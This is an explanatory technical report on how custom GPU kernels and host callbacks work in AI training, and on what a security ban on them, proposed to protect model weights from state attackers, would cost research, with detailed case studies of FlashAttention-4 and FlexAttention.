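# The research cost of banning custom kernels and callbacks in frontier AI training

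## Kernels, compilers and callbacks in a training run

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel, usually NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A kernel is a program that runs on such a chip and carries out one step of a computation, such as multiplying two matrices. Many kernels come from the chip maker or a compiler, but researchers also write their own, called custom kernels. They attach callbacks too, which send values from a running computation to the ordinary computer that controls the chip. One proposal for protecting the most valuable models from state attackers would ban both custom kernels and callbacks. The research cost of such a ban depends on what this code does in a training run. This section follows one training step from a researcher's Python file to the chip and back to show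 what the code does.

### From Python to the chip

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text and a loss function scores how wrong they are. The program then calculates how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Researchers write this in Python with a framework, usually PyTorch or JAX. Google's JAX separates the stages clearly, so it is the better example.

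The first stage is tracing. When a researcher calls a function marked for compilation, JAX runs the Python code once on placeholders that have only a shape and a number type, and records every operation. Google's tutorial *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit* demonstrates this with a print statement inside the function. The function prints on the first call, with an array of four numbers, but not on the second, because the print statement is not part of the compiled program. It prints again when given an array of five numbers, because a new shape requires a new trace. An ordinary Python "if" that tests a number in the array fails, because the placeholders used in tracing have no values to test.

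Tracing produces a computation graph, which describes the computation as standard operations and the data flowing between them. For the function 2x + y, JAX's *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation* shows a graph with two operations, a multiplication and an addition, each with its array type. JAX then translates the graph into StableHLO, a shared set of about 100 instructions, and passes it to the XLA compiler. XLA also accepts StableHLO from PyTorch and TensorFlow, according to the *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview* from OpenXLA, the open-source project behind the compiler.

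Here, a compiler turns the graph into kernels and a plan for running them. OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks* describes the passes in order. If the job runs on many chips, a partitioner divides the arrays among them and inserts collectives, operations in which many accelerators exchange or combine data. In a common arrangement, each chip processes its own part of the batch, and an all-reduce then sums the results so that every copy of the weights receives the same update. Later passes choose each array's memory layout, group operations into kernels and fix an order of execution, overlapping communication with arithmetic where they can. Finally, the compiler assigns every array a slice of one large buffer and reuses a slice once the computation no longer needs the array in it.

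The finished executable holds machine code, the memory layout and a list of work items, such as launching a kernel, calling a library function or starting a collective. Software on the host, the ordinary computer that controls the accelerator, carries out these items in order. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes launching a kernel as starting many threads that all execute the kernel's code in parallel. If the list contains many small kernels in a row, the host can record their launches once and then replay them all with a single command.

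At the end of each step, the host reads back what the function returned, typically the loss and a few statistics, and starts the next step. The function does not return intermediate values, and other arrays overwrite many of them in the buffer before the step ends, so a researcher who wants to inspect one has to arrange it beforehand.

### Memory traffic and fusion

How the compiler groups operations into kernels matters mostly because of memory. A GPU consists of many copies of one processing unit, the streaming multiprocessor. NVIDIA's *CUDA Refresher* lists the levels of storage around it: registers that belong to a single thread, shared memory and a small cache inside each multiprocessor, a larger cache that all multiprocessors share, and off-chip global memory. On AI accelerators, global memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the weights and any array that one kernel has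 to pass to another.

A GPU's shared memory is far smaller than its HBM. MLC's *Blackwell SM Architecture* puts the shared memory of each multiprocessor in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation at 228 kilobytes. By NVIDIA's figures, the Blackwell Ultra chip has 160 multiprocessors and 288 gigabytes of HBM, so its shared memory would total about 36 megabytes, or about one eight-thousandth of the HBM. Nearly all the data in a training run therefore has to move between HBM and the chip, often many times per step.

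The trip is slow relative to the arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, compares two times for any operation:

- arithmetic time = operations to perform ÷ operations per second
- transfer time = bytes to move ÷ bytes per second

A chip can usually compute and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a kernel takes. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and moves 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second to and from HBM. A kernel therefore has to do nearly 300 operations for each byte it moves before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. This ratio of operations to bytes is called arithmetic intensity.

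Large matrix multiplications meet that threshold because they use each number many times. Multiplying a B × D matrix by a D × F matrix takes 2BDF operations and, in 16-bit numbers, moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes. When B is small next to D and F, the intensity is close to B. In a language model, B is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the batch that each copy of the weights handles, and a few hundred are enough to meet the threshold. A dot product of two long vectors performs only half an operation per byte, however long the vectors are.

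A chip must do far more arithmetic per byte to stay busy when it exchanges data with another chip than when it reads from its own memory. In the textbook's example, two TPUs split a pair of matrices along a dimension D, multiply their halves, and then exchange partial sums over a link that carries 4.5 × 10¹⁰ bytes a second, about an eighteenth of the chip's HBM bandwidth. The arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if D exceeds 8,755.

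Elementwise operations, which treat each number in an array separately, do worst. The standard remedy is fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results stay in fast on-chip memory. For example, a fused kernel could double every number in an array of 12,582,912 two-byte numbers (about 25 megabytes), add one, and then take the hyperbolic tangent.

| | Read from HBM | Written to HBM | Total |
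|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel 1: double | 25 MB | 25 MB | 50 MB |
| Kernel 2: add one | 25 MB | 25 MB | 50 MB |
| Kernel 3: tanh | 25 MB | 25 MB | 50 MB |
| **Three separate kernels** | **75 MB** | **75 MB** | **151 MB** |
| **One fused kernel** | **25 MB** | **25 MB** | **50 MB** |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.) The arithmetic is the same with or without fusion. The separate kernels write two intermediate arrays to HBM, and the next kernel reads each one back. The fused kernel loads each number once, does all three operations in registers and stores the answer. At the H100's bandwidth, the transfers alone take at least 45 microseconds before fusion and 15 after. Counting the tangent as one operation, intensity rises from a quarter of an operation per byte to three quarters. The threshold of 300 applies to the chip's matrix units, while elementwise work runs on slower units. For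 the slower vector unit of one TPU, the textbook gives a break-even point of about three, which is still above the fused kernel's intensity.

Fusing a longer chain of operations saves more memory traffic. OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Emitters* gives the example of GELU, a function that many language models apply between matrix multiplications, on an array of the same size. GELU takes nine elementwise operations. Run separately, they would read a full array from HBM twelve times and write one nine times. XLA combines them into a single kernel that reads the input array once and writes the output array once.

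### Where kernels come from

Kernels have four sources, and a single training step can draw on all of them.

Chip makers supply kernels in vendor libraries. NVIDIA has cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, cuDNN for convolutions and for attention (the operation a language model uses to relate each token to others in the text), and NCCL for collectives. In JAX, the XLA compiler picks these libraries when it compiles the graph, so researchers do not call them directly. The libraries are fast and widely used, but they come as finished functions, so the compiler often cannot merge neighbouring operations into them.

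The compiler generates the second kind itself. For some operations, such as sums over an array, XLA emits low-level code directly. For fusions that include a matrix multiplication, it uses Triton, a GPU programming language and compiler from OpenAI. OpenXLA's running example multiplies two matrices, scales the product by 0.125 and flips its sign. The compiler reduces the traced graph's eight instructions, counting inputs and constants, to one Triton kernel. It also selects the size of the blocks that the kernel processes at a time.

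Triton is also a kernel language, which people use to write kernels by hand at a higher level than machine code. Pallas, an extension of JAX, is another. The programmer decides how to split arrays into blocks and when to bring each block on chip, and a compiler handles the lower-level details. A Pallas kernel that adds two vectors is four lines of Python that receive references to two inputs and an output, load the inputs into the fastest memory, add them and store the sum. JAX's *Pallas Design*, a record of the early design decisions, calls Pallas an "escape hatch". It argues that XLA compiles most programs well, but some users hit the compiler's limits, and new research takes time to reach the compiler. Experts can get ahead with hand-tuned kernels, and the compiler may later absorb the techniques that worked.

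CUDA, NVIDIA's own programming system, is lower-level than the kernel languages, as is machine-level code such as PTX, an instruction set that covers several generations of NVIDIA chips. At this level, programmers manage threads and memory directly, which gives them more control but takes more work. *Pallas Design* warns that even experts struggle to write an efficient matrix multiplication in CUDA. Programmers often end up with a family of programs instead of one. FlashInfer, a library of hand-tuned CUDA kernels for running finished language models, generates CUDA source code on demand and compiles it the first time someone uses it. One of its attention kernels needs a separate binary for every combination of number type and attention-head size.

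A custom kernel is one that researchers or their AI tools have written in a kernel language, in CUDA or in machine-level code. Either a compiler or a person can write a Triton kernel, so the language alone does not show whether the kernel is custom.

### How outside code enters the graph

A compiled graph contains only operations that the compiler can handle, so XLA represents a custom kernel as a custom call, a node in the graph that runs outside code. JAX's *Foreign function interface (FFI)* uses one to run a normalisation routine, which rescales each row of an array by its root mean square. The printed graph shows the whole routine as one line, which gives its name, one numerical setting, and the shapes and memory layouts of the input and output arrays. The line doesn't show the calculation, because the routine's code is in a separate library that a different compiler has already turned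 into machine instructions. XLA looks up the routine by name at run time and calls it.

JAX's documentation describes such a call as "an opaque black box". JAX cannot derive gradients through the call, so the researcher has to supply the backward computation as well. XLA cannot fuse the operations on either side into it, so its inputs and outputs go through HBM. Each row in the example is independent, so four chips could each normalise their own rows without exchanging data, but XLA cannot determine this. By default, it copies the entire array to every chip, runs the routine on the whole array on each one, and discards most of each result. The programmer can prevent this with a few extra lines of code.

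XLA uses custom calls to run researchers' own code, but also to call cuBLAS and cuDNN and to mark where the partitioner should divide an array. Finding a custom call in a graph therefore proves little until one looks up the name it points to.

PyTorch's counterpart is the custom operator. According to PyTorch's *Custom Operators* (2025), the compiler, torch.compile, runs a custom operator as written and never traces into it. The document recommends custom operators for code that calls C++ or CUDA and for Python functions that the tracer cannot handle.

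OpenXLA's *XLA Custom Calls* describes the function behind a GPU custom call as an ordinary CPU function that receives pointers to arrays in the GPU's memory and can then launch a kernel, call cuBLAS or do something else. FlashInfer's route into JAX adds another layer. The custom call leads to a bridge library, which calls a short user-written Python function. That function puts the arguments in the right order and calls the CUDA kernel.

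A host callback is a call from a running accelerator program to a function on the host. The function can be any Python code, such as code that prints a number, writes an array to disk, or raises an alarm when a value stops being finite. JAX offers several types of callback, which differ mainly in what the compiler may assume about the function. A plain print statement runs once, during tracing, and receives only placeholders, whereas a callback runs during the step and receives the actual values. The compiler can no more analyze the Python function than it can a CUDA library. The graph records only that certain arrays go out and, perhaps, that others come back.

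Outside code of this kind can read any memory the program can reach, including the model's weights, because every thread of a GPU kernel can access global memory, as SemiAnalysis notes. Passing the code only one small array does not confine it to that array, because the code receives an address in GPU memory and XLA packs a computation's arrays side by side in one large buffer.

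## What a ban would forbid and how to measure its cost

A kernel or callback that can read a model's weights can also help an attacker copy them. Anyone trying to keep the weights from a hostile state needs a rule about which code may run with access to them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose such a rule in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a nonprofit project that works with security staff from the leading AI labs. The proposed rule is strict, but researchers could still run their own kernels after a review. A ban on custom kernels would go further, and how much it would hinder research depends on exactly what it forbids.

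### Code signing in the SL5 standard

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top of a scale that RAND, an American research organization, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Level 1 should stop most amateurs, and level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At level 5, RAND calls for strong limits on software suppliers, such as using only code that the lab develops itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. In-house kernels could meet this condition. RAND considered level 5 unachievable in 2024, and the task force wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

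The SL5 draft covers models that a lab has designated as needing this much protection. Systems with direct access to their weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. The lab trains, fine-tunes and runs the models there, and also does interpretability research, which examines how a model works internally. Before a program can run in an enclave, the lab must test it, sign it cryptographically and add it to an allowlist. The draft also prohibits interactive coding in the enclaves, so a researcher could not open a notebook there, type a few lines of code and look at the result.

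Each accelerator must also check the signature on all code before running it, including every compiled kernel. This would affect even researchers who never write a kernel, because a compiler's output is new code too. Each time JAX recompiled a function for a new input shape, the lab would have to sign another binary. The draft also requires accelerators to encrypt data before the host can reach it, so a callback that runs as an ordinary Python function on the host could not read the values it received, even if the lab had signed the function.

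An attacker could leak the weights by chaining together kernels that had each been signed. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip's firmware could check that kernels run in an approved order, or that the lab could restrict its workloads to fused kernels it has verified. The second defence would be hard to combine with a ban on custom kernels, since labs would probably have to write many of the fused kernels themselves. The draft lists as an open question whether these defences are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability, which make up most of what researchers do with a model's weights.

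The standard is an allow-by-exception rule, not a full ban. A researcher's new kernel can run on protected weights after approval, whereas a ban would forbid this however carefully someone had inspected the kernel. The draft also lets researchers try unreviewed code in confined environments on the closed network, away from the protected weights.

### Three versions of a ban

A ban would sort code by its origin, and it could draw the line in at least three places.

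| Rule | What may run | A researcher's handwritten kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor libraries only | Kernels from the chip maker, such as cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL | Refused |
| Full ban | Vendor libraries, plus kernels that a vetted compiler generates from standard operations | Refused |
| Approved languages | All of the above, plus anything in an approved kernel language, such as Triton, Pallas or CuTe DSL | Allowed if the language is on the list |

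The vendor-only rule would forbid even the kernels that XLA generates. These include many of the kernels for a standard model, such as the fused GELU kernel described earlier. Without them, a lab would have to build those steps from the functions the chip maker ships, and would lose much of the benefit of fusion.

A full ban still allows the compiler's kernels, but it is not always clear which kernels count as the compiler's. *Flex Attention* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a PyTorch tool for building variants of attention. The researcher writes a few lines of ordinary PyTorch that change the scores between pairs of tokens or mask some of them out. PyTorch's compiler translates those lines into Triton and inserts them into a template for the forward pass, the backward pass or text generation. The compiler produces the final kernel, but people wrote the three templates by hand.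 Under a full ban, researchers would keep a large family of attention variants if the body that vets the compiler also vets the templates, but would lose it if that body treats the templates as custom kernels.

A ban that exempts approved languages would still permit much of what researchers write. For example, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) wrote FlashAttention-4, a fused attention kernel for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, entirely in CuTe DSL, an NVIDIA kernel language that programmers use from Python. Approving CuTe DSL would seem to permit the whole kernel. However, CuTe DSL also lets programmers insert machine-level PTX code, and FlashAttention-4 uses PTX for operations that the language did not yet fully support. A rule that approved the language but barred embedded PTX would forbid the kernel as written.

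A similar question arises about extensions to Triton. In forward-pass tests by Zadouri and colleagues, FlashAttention-4 ran 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel. About six months later, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) presented an attention kernel written in TLX, an extended form of Triton that gives programmers direct control over on-chip storage and work scheduling. The TLX kernel was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average across 24 test cases, although it was 1.5% slower in the forward pass when each token could attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The two Triton kernels use different algorithms, so the language does not account for the whole gap between them. Still, a rule that approves "Triton" could slow a lab down a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the approval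 covers TLX.

It is less clear how much security a list of approved languages would add. The rule controls which compiler builds a kernel, but a Triton kernel can still read memory unrelated to its task. A lab worried about state attackers would probably want to inspect each kernel anyway, which would be close to the SL5 process.

Host callbacks are not kernels, so whether to ban them is a separate decision under all three rules. Allowing kernels written in approved languages, rather than only those in vendor libraries, would restore a lot of speed but would not lift a ban on callbacks.

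### Four kinds of loss

No published study appears to have measured the research cost of such a ban, so any estimate has to combine measurements of the separate parts of that cost. Expert opinion is not much help. Among the measures at security levels 4 and 5, the security and AI experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed most about those likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture, and estimates of their costs and benefits varied widely.

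A ban could cause four kinds of loss. A training run might take longer, it might no longer fit in memory, or it might finish normally but without letting researchers observe something they could observe before. Researchers might also never try some ideas in a training run at all. Slower runs are the easiest loss to measure, and more money or chips can make up for them, but the other three may matter more.

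### Estimating the slowdown

Suppose that operation i takes up a fraction fᵢ of each training step, and that the best replacement under the ban takes sᵢ times as long. The replacement adds fᵢ(sᵢ − 1) of the original step time. If T is the old step time and T′ the new one, adding up all the affected operations gives:

T′/T = 1 + Σ fᵢ(sᵢ − 1)

If an operation accounts for 20% of the step time and its replacement takes 1.3 times as long, the step takes 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% longer, and a 90-day run would last 95 days. If the replacement takes 2.7 times as long, the step takes 0.2 × 1.7 = 34% longer, and the run would last 121 days. With a 34% slowdown, a lab with a fixed number of chips would complete about a quarter fewer runs in a year.

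The 20% share is only an illustration, but the two slowdowns come from the FlashAttention-4 tests. They are the largest gaps that Zadouri and colleagues report between their kernel and, respectively, version 9.13 of NVIDIA's cuDNN library and the Triton kernel. The full range for the forward pass looks like this:

| Replacement for FlashAttention-4 | Slowdown (s) | Added step time if attention is 20% of the step | Length of a 90-day run |
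|---|---|---|---|
| Newer versions of cuDNN | About 1 | About 0% | About 90 days |
| cuDNN 9.13 | 1.1 to 1.3 | 2% to 6% | 92 to 95 days |
| Triton kernel | 2.1 to 2.7 | 22% to 34% | 110 to 121 days |

These figures are rough because training also needs the backward pass, where the gaps may differ. The larger slowdown is a better estimate for a researcher who wants a form of attention that cuDNN lacks and has to use a less optimized kernel. It does not apply to a lab that can use cuDNN for the same computation.

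A lab limited to vendor kernels would lose almost no speed with newer versions of cuDNN, because the FlashAttention-4 team worked with NVIDIA's developers to add some of the new techniques to the library. A vendor-only rule would have slowed the lab only until then, but the improvement depended on people who were free to write custom kernels. A ban that covered only protected weights would leave outside researchers free to keep doing this work. It would still slow these improvements if the labs under the ban had the most reason to write the next kernel.

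The formula also assumes that operations run one after another. When communication overlaps with arithmetic, slower communication lengthens the step only by the time it continues after the arithmetic has finished. For operations that overlap, researchers would have to time the whole step with and without the custom kernel.

### Losses that the formula misses

The formula needs a finite slowdown for each operation, but a run that does not fit in memory has no finite slowdown. Attention can exceed memory without a fused kernel because the plain method builds a table with one score for every pair of tokens in every attention head (one of several copies of the operation that run in parallel). For a sequence of 32,768 tokens and 16 heads, one of the set-ups in the FlashAttention-4 tests, that table takes about 34 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. The backward pass needs a table of the same size for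 each layer, and the tables for nine layers would exceed the 288 gigabytes of memory on a Blackwell Ultra chip.

Researchers can reduce memory use by recomputing the tables during the backward pass, processing the sequence in pieces or spreading the work over more chips, but these workarounds take more time or money. Vendor libraries also include fused kernels for common forms of attention. The memory problem therefore mainly affects unusual designs and long sequences, where the workarounds may be too slow or expensive.

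For callbacks, the formula can even make a ban look like a speedup. Removing a callback that accounts for 2% of a step gives T′/T = 0.98, but this ratio leaves out the value of the information the callback provided. A researcher investigating a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss, may need to see values from inside a particular layer at the step where the spike began, before other arrays overwrite them. Under a ban, the compiled function could still return some of those values as extra outputs, but someone would have to choose them in advance and find the memory to hold them.

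Step-time comparisons leave out ideas that nobody tries. Dong and colleagues describe a "software lottery" in attention research: if existing kernels do not support a variant, slow runs and memory limits can discourage people from exploring it. Combining variants makes the problem worse, because each combination may need its own kernel. According to *CuBridge* (2026), a paper on using language models to write attention kernels, expert libraries still support only a few variants, and compiler-based systems are often slower than hand-tuned kernels.

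A slow kernel can also make a good idea look bad. Suppose a lab gives two model designs the same number of chip-hours and keeps the one with the lower loss. If one design has to use a kernel that runs at less than half the speed, it will train on fewer examples and may be rejected for that reason alone. The lab would record the idea as a failure, with no sign that the ban had contributed.

The evidence for this last kind of loss is suggestive but limited. Dong and colleagues point to released models that use non-standard attention: Mistral-7B limits each token to a sliding window of nearby tokens, Gemma-2 caps the attention scores, and MPT-7B penalizes distant tokens. These cases show that unusual variants can be worth having, but they include only ideas that made it into released models. Nobody has counted the ones that researchers dropped because the right kernel did not exist.

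## Fused attention and its variants

Researchers often redesign attention, and on long sequences even the standard version is impractical without a fused kernel. A ban that permits compilers would do little harm to this research if compilers could supply fast kernels for new designs. Compilers can already do this for a large family of designs, but the fastest results start from a handwritten kernel.

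### Why attention needs fusion

An attention head gives every token three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query with the other's key. The output for each token is an average of the values, with more weight on the tokens that scored highly. For N tokens and vectors of length d, the queries, keys and values form three N × d matrices, Q, K and V, and the calculation is:

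S = QKᵀ/√d

P = softmax(S)

O = PV

The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so each row of P holds positive weights that add up to one.

S is the table of scores from the earlier memory estimate, and P is the same size. At 32,768 tokens, each takes 2.1 gigabytes per head in 16-bit numbers, or 137 gigabytes per layer and sequence for 64 heads. The inputs Q, K and V and the output O are much smaller. With d = 128, each takes 8.4 megabytes per head.

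An unfused program writes S to HBM, reads it back for the softmax, writes P, and reads P back for the last multiplication. For 64 heads, this moves about 550 gigabytes. On an H100 the transfers would take at least 164 milliseconds, while the two matrix multiplications would take 36 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate, at 4N²d operations per head. The ratio is the same for shorter sequences because the operations and the bytes both grow with N². The program performs d/2 = 64 operations per byte, and the H100 needs nearly 300 to keep its matrix units busy.

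FlashAttention, a kernel that Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids almost all of this traffic by keeping S and P on the chip. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that FlashAttention runs two to three times as fast as standard PyTorch attention.

FlashAttention also avoids storing P for the backward pass. It saves one number per row and recomputes the rest. This adds a fifth matrix multiplication to the four that the backward pass needs anyway, but reduces the saved data for one head at 32,768 tokens from 2.1 gigabytes to about 130 kilobytes.

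### Tiles and a running softmax

The softmax makes this fusion difficult. Each weight depends on the total for its entire row, so a kernel would seem to need the whole row before multiplying anything by V. Large scores cause a second problem because their exponentials overflow. Software normally prevents this by first subtracting the row's largest score, but a kernel that reads the row in pieces cannot determine that score until it reaches the end.

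FlashAttention gets around both problems with running totals. It loads a block of queries into on-chip memory and then works through the keys and values one block at a time. For each query it keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (ℓ) and an output that it has not yet normalized (O). When block j arrives, with scores Sⱼ and values Vⱼ, the kernel updates all three:

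mⱼ = max(mⱼ₋₁, rowmax(Sⱼ))

ℓⱼ = exp(mⱼ₋₁ − mⱼ) · ℓⱼ₋₁ + rowsum(exp(Sⱼ − mⱼ))

Oⱼ = exp(mⱼ₋₁ − mⱼ) · Oⱼ₋₁ + exp(Sⱼ − mⱼ) · Vⱼ

The factor exp(mⱼ₋₁ − mⱼ) rescales the old totals from the previous maximum to the current one. After the last block, the kernel divides O by ℓ.

For example, suppose one query has scores of 1, 3, 5 and 2, the matching values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the kernel reads them two at a time.

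| After reading | m | ℓ | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 and 3 | 3 | 1.135 | 21.35 |
| Scores 5 and 2 | 5 | 1.203 | 34.88 |

When the score of 5 appears, the kernel multiplies the old ℓ and O by exp(3 − 5), or about 0.135, before adding the new terms. The answer is 34.88 ÷ 1.203, or about 29.0, the same as an ordinary softmax over all four scores gives. The method is exact apart from rounding. However, rounding in this kernel can destabilize training at low precision.

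General-purpose compilers have had difficulty generating this method automatically. Dong and colleagues point out that compilers usually optimize one matrix multiplication at a time, while attention needs two in the same kernel. The running softmax also requires an algebraic change that a compiler will not produce by regrouping the operations it was given. Mirage, a research compiler, could generate a fused forward pass from basic operations, but it omitted the subtraction of the maximum and had no backward pass.

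### FlashAttention-4 and the exponential bottleneck

Fused attention code may need to be rewritten for a new chip generation, even though the method carries over. FlashAttention-3, written for NVIDIA's Hopper chips such as the H100, does not run on the newer Blackwell chips because NVIDIA replaced the matrix instructions it relied on. FlashAttention-2 runs on Blackwell, but more slowly than FlashAttention-4. For sequences of 32,768 tokens on a B200, a Blackwell chip, NVIDIA reports that FlashAttention-4 is 3.6 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and 3.15 times as fast in the backward pass.

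Blackwell also moved the bottleneck. Zadouri and colleagues counted the clock cycles that one multiprocessor needs for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys with d = 128. The tensor cores, which multiply matrices, perform 8,192 operations per cycle, twice as many as on Hopper, but the unit that computes exponentials still performs 16.

- matrix multiplication: 4 × 128³ ÷ 8,192 = 1,024 cycles
- exponentials: 128² ÷ 16 = 1,024 cycles

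On Hopper the matrix multiplications would take 2,048 cycles, so a kernel could compute the exponentials at the same time and finish them first. On a B200 the two take equally long, so any gap in the overlap slows the kernel down. The backward pass is limited instead by moving data through shared memory, which takes 3,328 cycles, compared with 2,560 for the matrix multiplications.

FlashAttention-4 works on two blocks of queries at once, so that the tensor cores can process one block while other units compute the softmax for the second. It also reduces the load on the exponential unit by computing 10% to 25% of the exponentials in software, on the chip's general-purpose multiply-add units. The kernel splits 2ˣ into a whole-number power, which it obtains by changing the number's exponent bits, and a fractional power, which it approximates with a polynomial. Zadouri and colleagues found that,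 with a cubic polynomial, 99% of results were within one rounding step of the hardware's answer in the 16-bit format that attention uses.

FlashAttention-4 also saves work in the running softmax. Most new blocks raise the maximum only slightly, if at all, so the kernel rescales the old totals only when they would shrink by a factor of more than 256. The final division still gives the right answer because the kernel tracks the scale it used. In the backward pass, the kernel uses a Blackwell feature that lets two multiprocessors share their inputs, which cuts shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles.

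In the forward pass, FlashAttention-4 reached 1,613 trillion operations per second on a B200, 71% of the theoretical maximum. (A blog post by Zadouri and colleagues gives 1,605.) Its lead over cuDNN 9.13 and Triton, described earlier, was measured in the same tests.

The TLX kernel that outperformed FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average was also written by hand, so it is not evidence that compilers have caught up. Stashuk and colleagues decided which groups of threads load data, multiply matrices or compute the softmax, and how many registers to request for most of them. When no mask applies and d = 128, their kernel fixes in advance the number it subtracts from the scores, so it never corrects the running totals. It also replaces every exponential in the main loop with a faster approximation.

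These shortcuts reduce accuracy. Without a mask, the largest relative error in the query gradients was 1.5%, compared with 0.24% for FlashAttention-4, although both kernels passed the same accuracy test. Scores outside a certain range can also make the approximation return invalid numbers, so a lab would have to enforce the range or fall back on the ordinary exponential. A reviewer would need to judge whether the kernel's errors are acceptable as well as whether it could leak weights.

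The same paper has the most recent comparison with cuDNN. It covers unmasked attention on a B200 limited to 750 watts and averages the results over five sequence lengths.

| Kernel | Forward (trillion operations per second) | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| cuDNN | 960 | 732 |
| FlashAttention-4 | 988 | 758 |
| TLX, August 2026 version | 1,128 | 999 |

The paper does not name the cuDNN version. The TLX figures are estimates from timing ratios, and the FlashAttention-4 measurements come from a different B200, so the 3% gap between cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 means little. The gap to TLX is larger, with cuDNN taking an estimated 1.3 times as long for the forward and backward passes together, given that the backward pass involves 2.5 times as many operations as the forward pass. If attention takes 20% of a training step, that adds about 6% to the step. Even a rule that allowed only vendor libraries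 would therefore lengthen training with standard attention by single-digit percentages.

### Kernels from a few lines of Python

Vendor libraries support a short list of attention variants. FlexAttention, the PyTorch tool by Dong and colleagues, covers many more, because researchers describe a variant with one or two short functions. This pair restricts each token to itself and the 1,024 tokens before it, and lowers the scores of distant tokens:

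```python
def mask(batch, head, q, k):
    return (q >= k) & (q - k <= 1024)

def score(s, batch, head, q, k):
    return s + slope[head] * (k - q)
```

Here q and k are the positions of the two tokens, s is their original score, and "slope" is a table with one number per head. The compiler works out the gradient of the score function and inserts it, along with both functions, into its handwritten templates. Researchers can combine masks with "and" and "or", so they do not need a new kernel for every combination.

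FlexAttention also uses the mask to avoid unnecessary computation. Before running the kernel, it divides the table of scores into blocks, typically 128 × 128, and checks which ones contain any visible pairs. At 32,768 tokens there are 65,536 blocks, and the mask above leaves visible pairs in only 2,268 of them, or 3.5%. The kernel skips the rest. In most rows of blocks, seven of the nine remaining blocks are fully visible, so the kernel computes them without evaluating the mask. Skipping that evaluation improves performance by about 15% for common patterns.

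FlexAttention ran at 0.68 to 1.43 times the speed of FlashAttention-2 on variants that both support. It made training 2.4 times as fast in a test with torchtune, a PyTorch library for fine-tuning language models. The gain was smaller in *Block Diffusion* (2025), which describes a language model that generates text a block at a time and needs an unusual mask. Switching from FlashAttention kernels with a custom mask to FlexAttention made the model's forward pass about 15% faster.

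FlexAttention was a response to the software lottery discussed earlier. According to *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*, a PyTorch post by the tool's developers, dozens of papers now cite FlexAttention and more than a thousand code repositories have adopted it. This adoption fits the lottery argument, but the counts don't measure how many of those projects would have gone ahead with a slow kernel.

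The post also says that when researchers find a variant that works, they then need more speed than FlexAttention provides, so an expert has to rewrite it at a lower level. On Hopper, FlexAttention originally ran at about 80% of the speed of FlashAttention-3 and now runs at about 60%, even though both have improved. On Blackwell, the gap between FlexAttention and the best kernels grew much wider because the Triton template cannot express the overlapping that those kernels depend on.

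The FlexAttention developers did not fix this by improving the compiler. They worked with the FlashAttention-4 team to turn that kernel into a new template, with one opening for the score and mask functions and another for the list of blocks to visit. The compiler now generates the inserted code in CuTe DSL. On a B200, the new template was faster than the Triton one by these factors:

| Variant | Forward | Backward |
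|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty (ALiBi) | 1.2 to 2.1 | 1.9 to 2.9 |
| Sliding window | 1.4 to 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Separate documents in one sequence | Up to 2.7 | Up to 3 |

The developers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 64 H100s for 1,000 steps with each of the two templates, and both runs reached a loss of about 3.7.

Under a full ban, researchers can try a new mask at close to the speed of a handwritten kernel if the people vetting the compiler accept the new template. If they accept only the Triton template, attention might take twice as long, and a training step that spent 20% of its time on attention would take 20% longer.

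The new template cannot compute gradients for a table of learned numbers added to the scores, so a researcher who wants to train such a table has to use the Triton version. It also builds any ordinary number that a function uses into the kernel. Changing a cap on the scores from 30 to 50 therefore makes the compiler produce a second kernel, which the SL5 draft would require the lab to sign.

FlexAttention is also slow on long sequences when the mask changes with every batch, because it must evaluate the mask function on every pair of tokens for each batch, then again inside partly visible blocks. *CompileMask* (2026) presents a compiler that analyzes the function once to find where visibility changes along each row. A small generated kernel computes these positions for each batch, so the attention kernel needs only a few integer operations to check a pair. Its forward pass ran up to 3.3 times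 as fast as FlexAttention's. In production at JD.com, a Chinese retailer where some of the work took place, an 80-line mask function replaced about 1,300 lines of handwritten kernel, and development time fell from days to hours. The compiler handles only masks, so it doesn't help researchers who want to change the attention scores.

### Compiling attention without a template

A template restricts researchers to designs that share its overall structure. *Flashlight* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction by extending PyTorch's compiler to generate fused attention kernels from ordinary PyTorch code.

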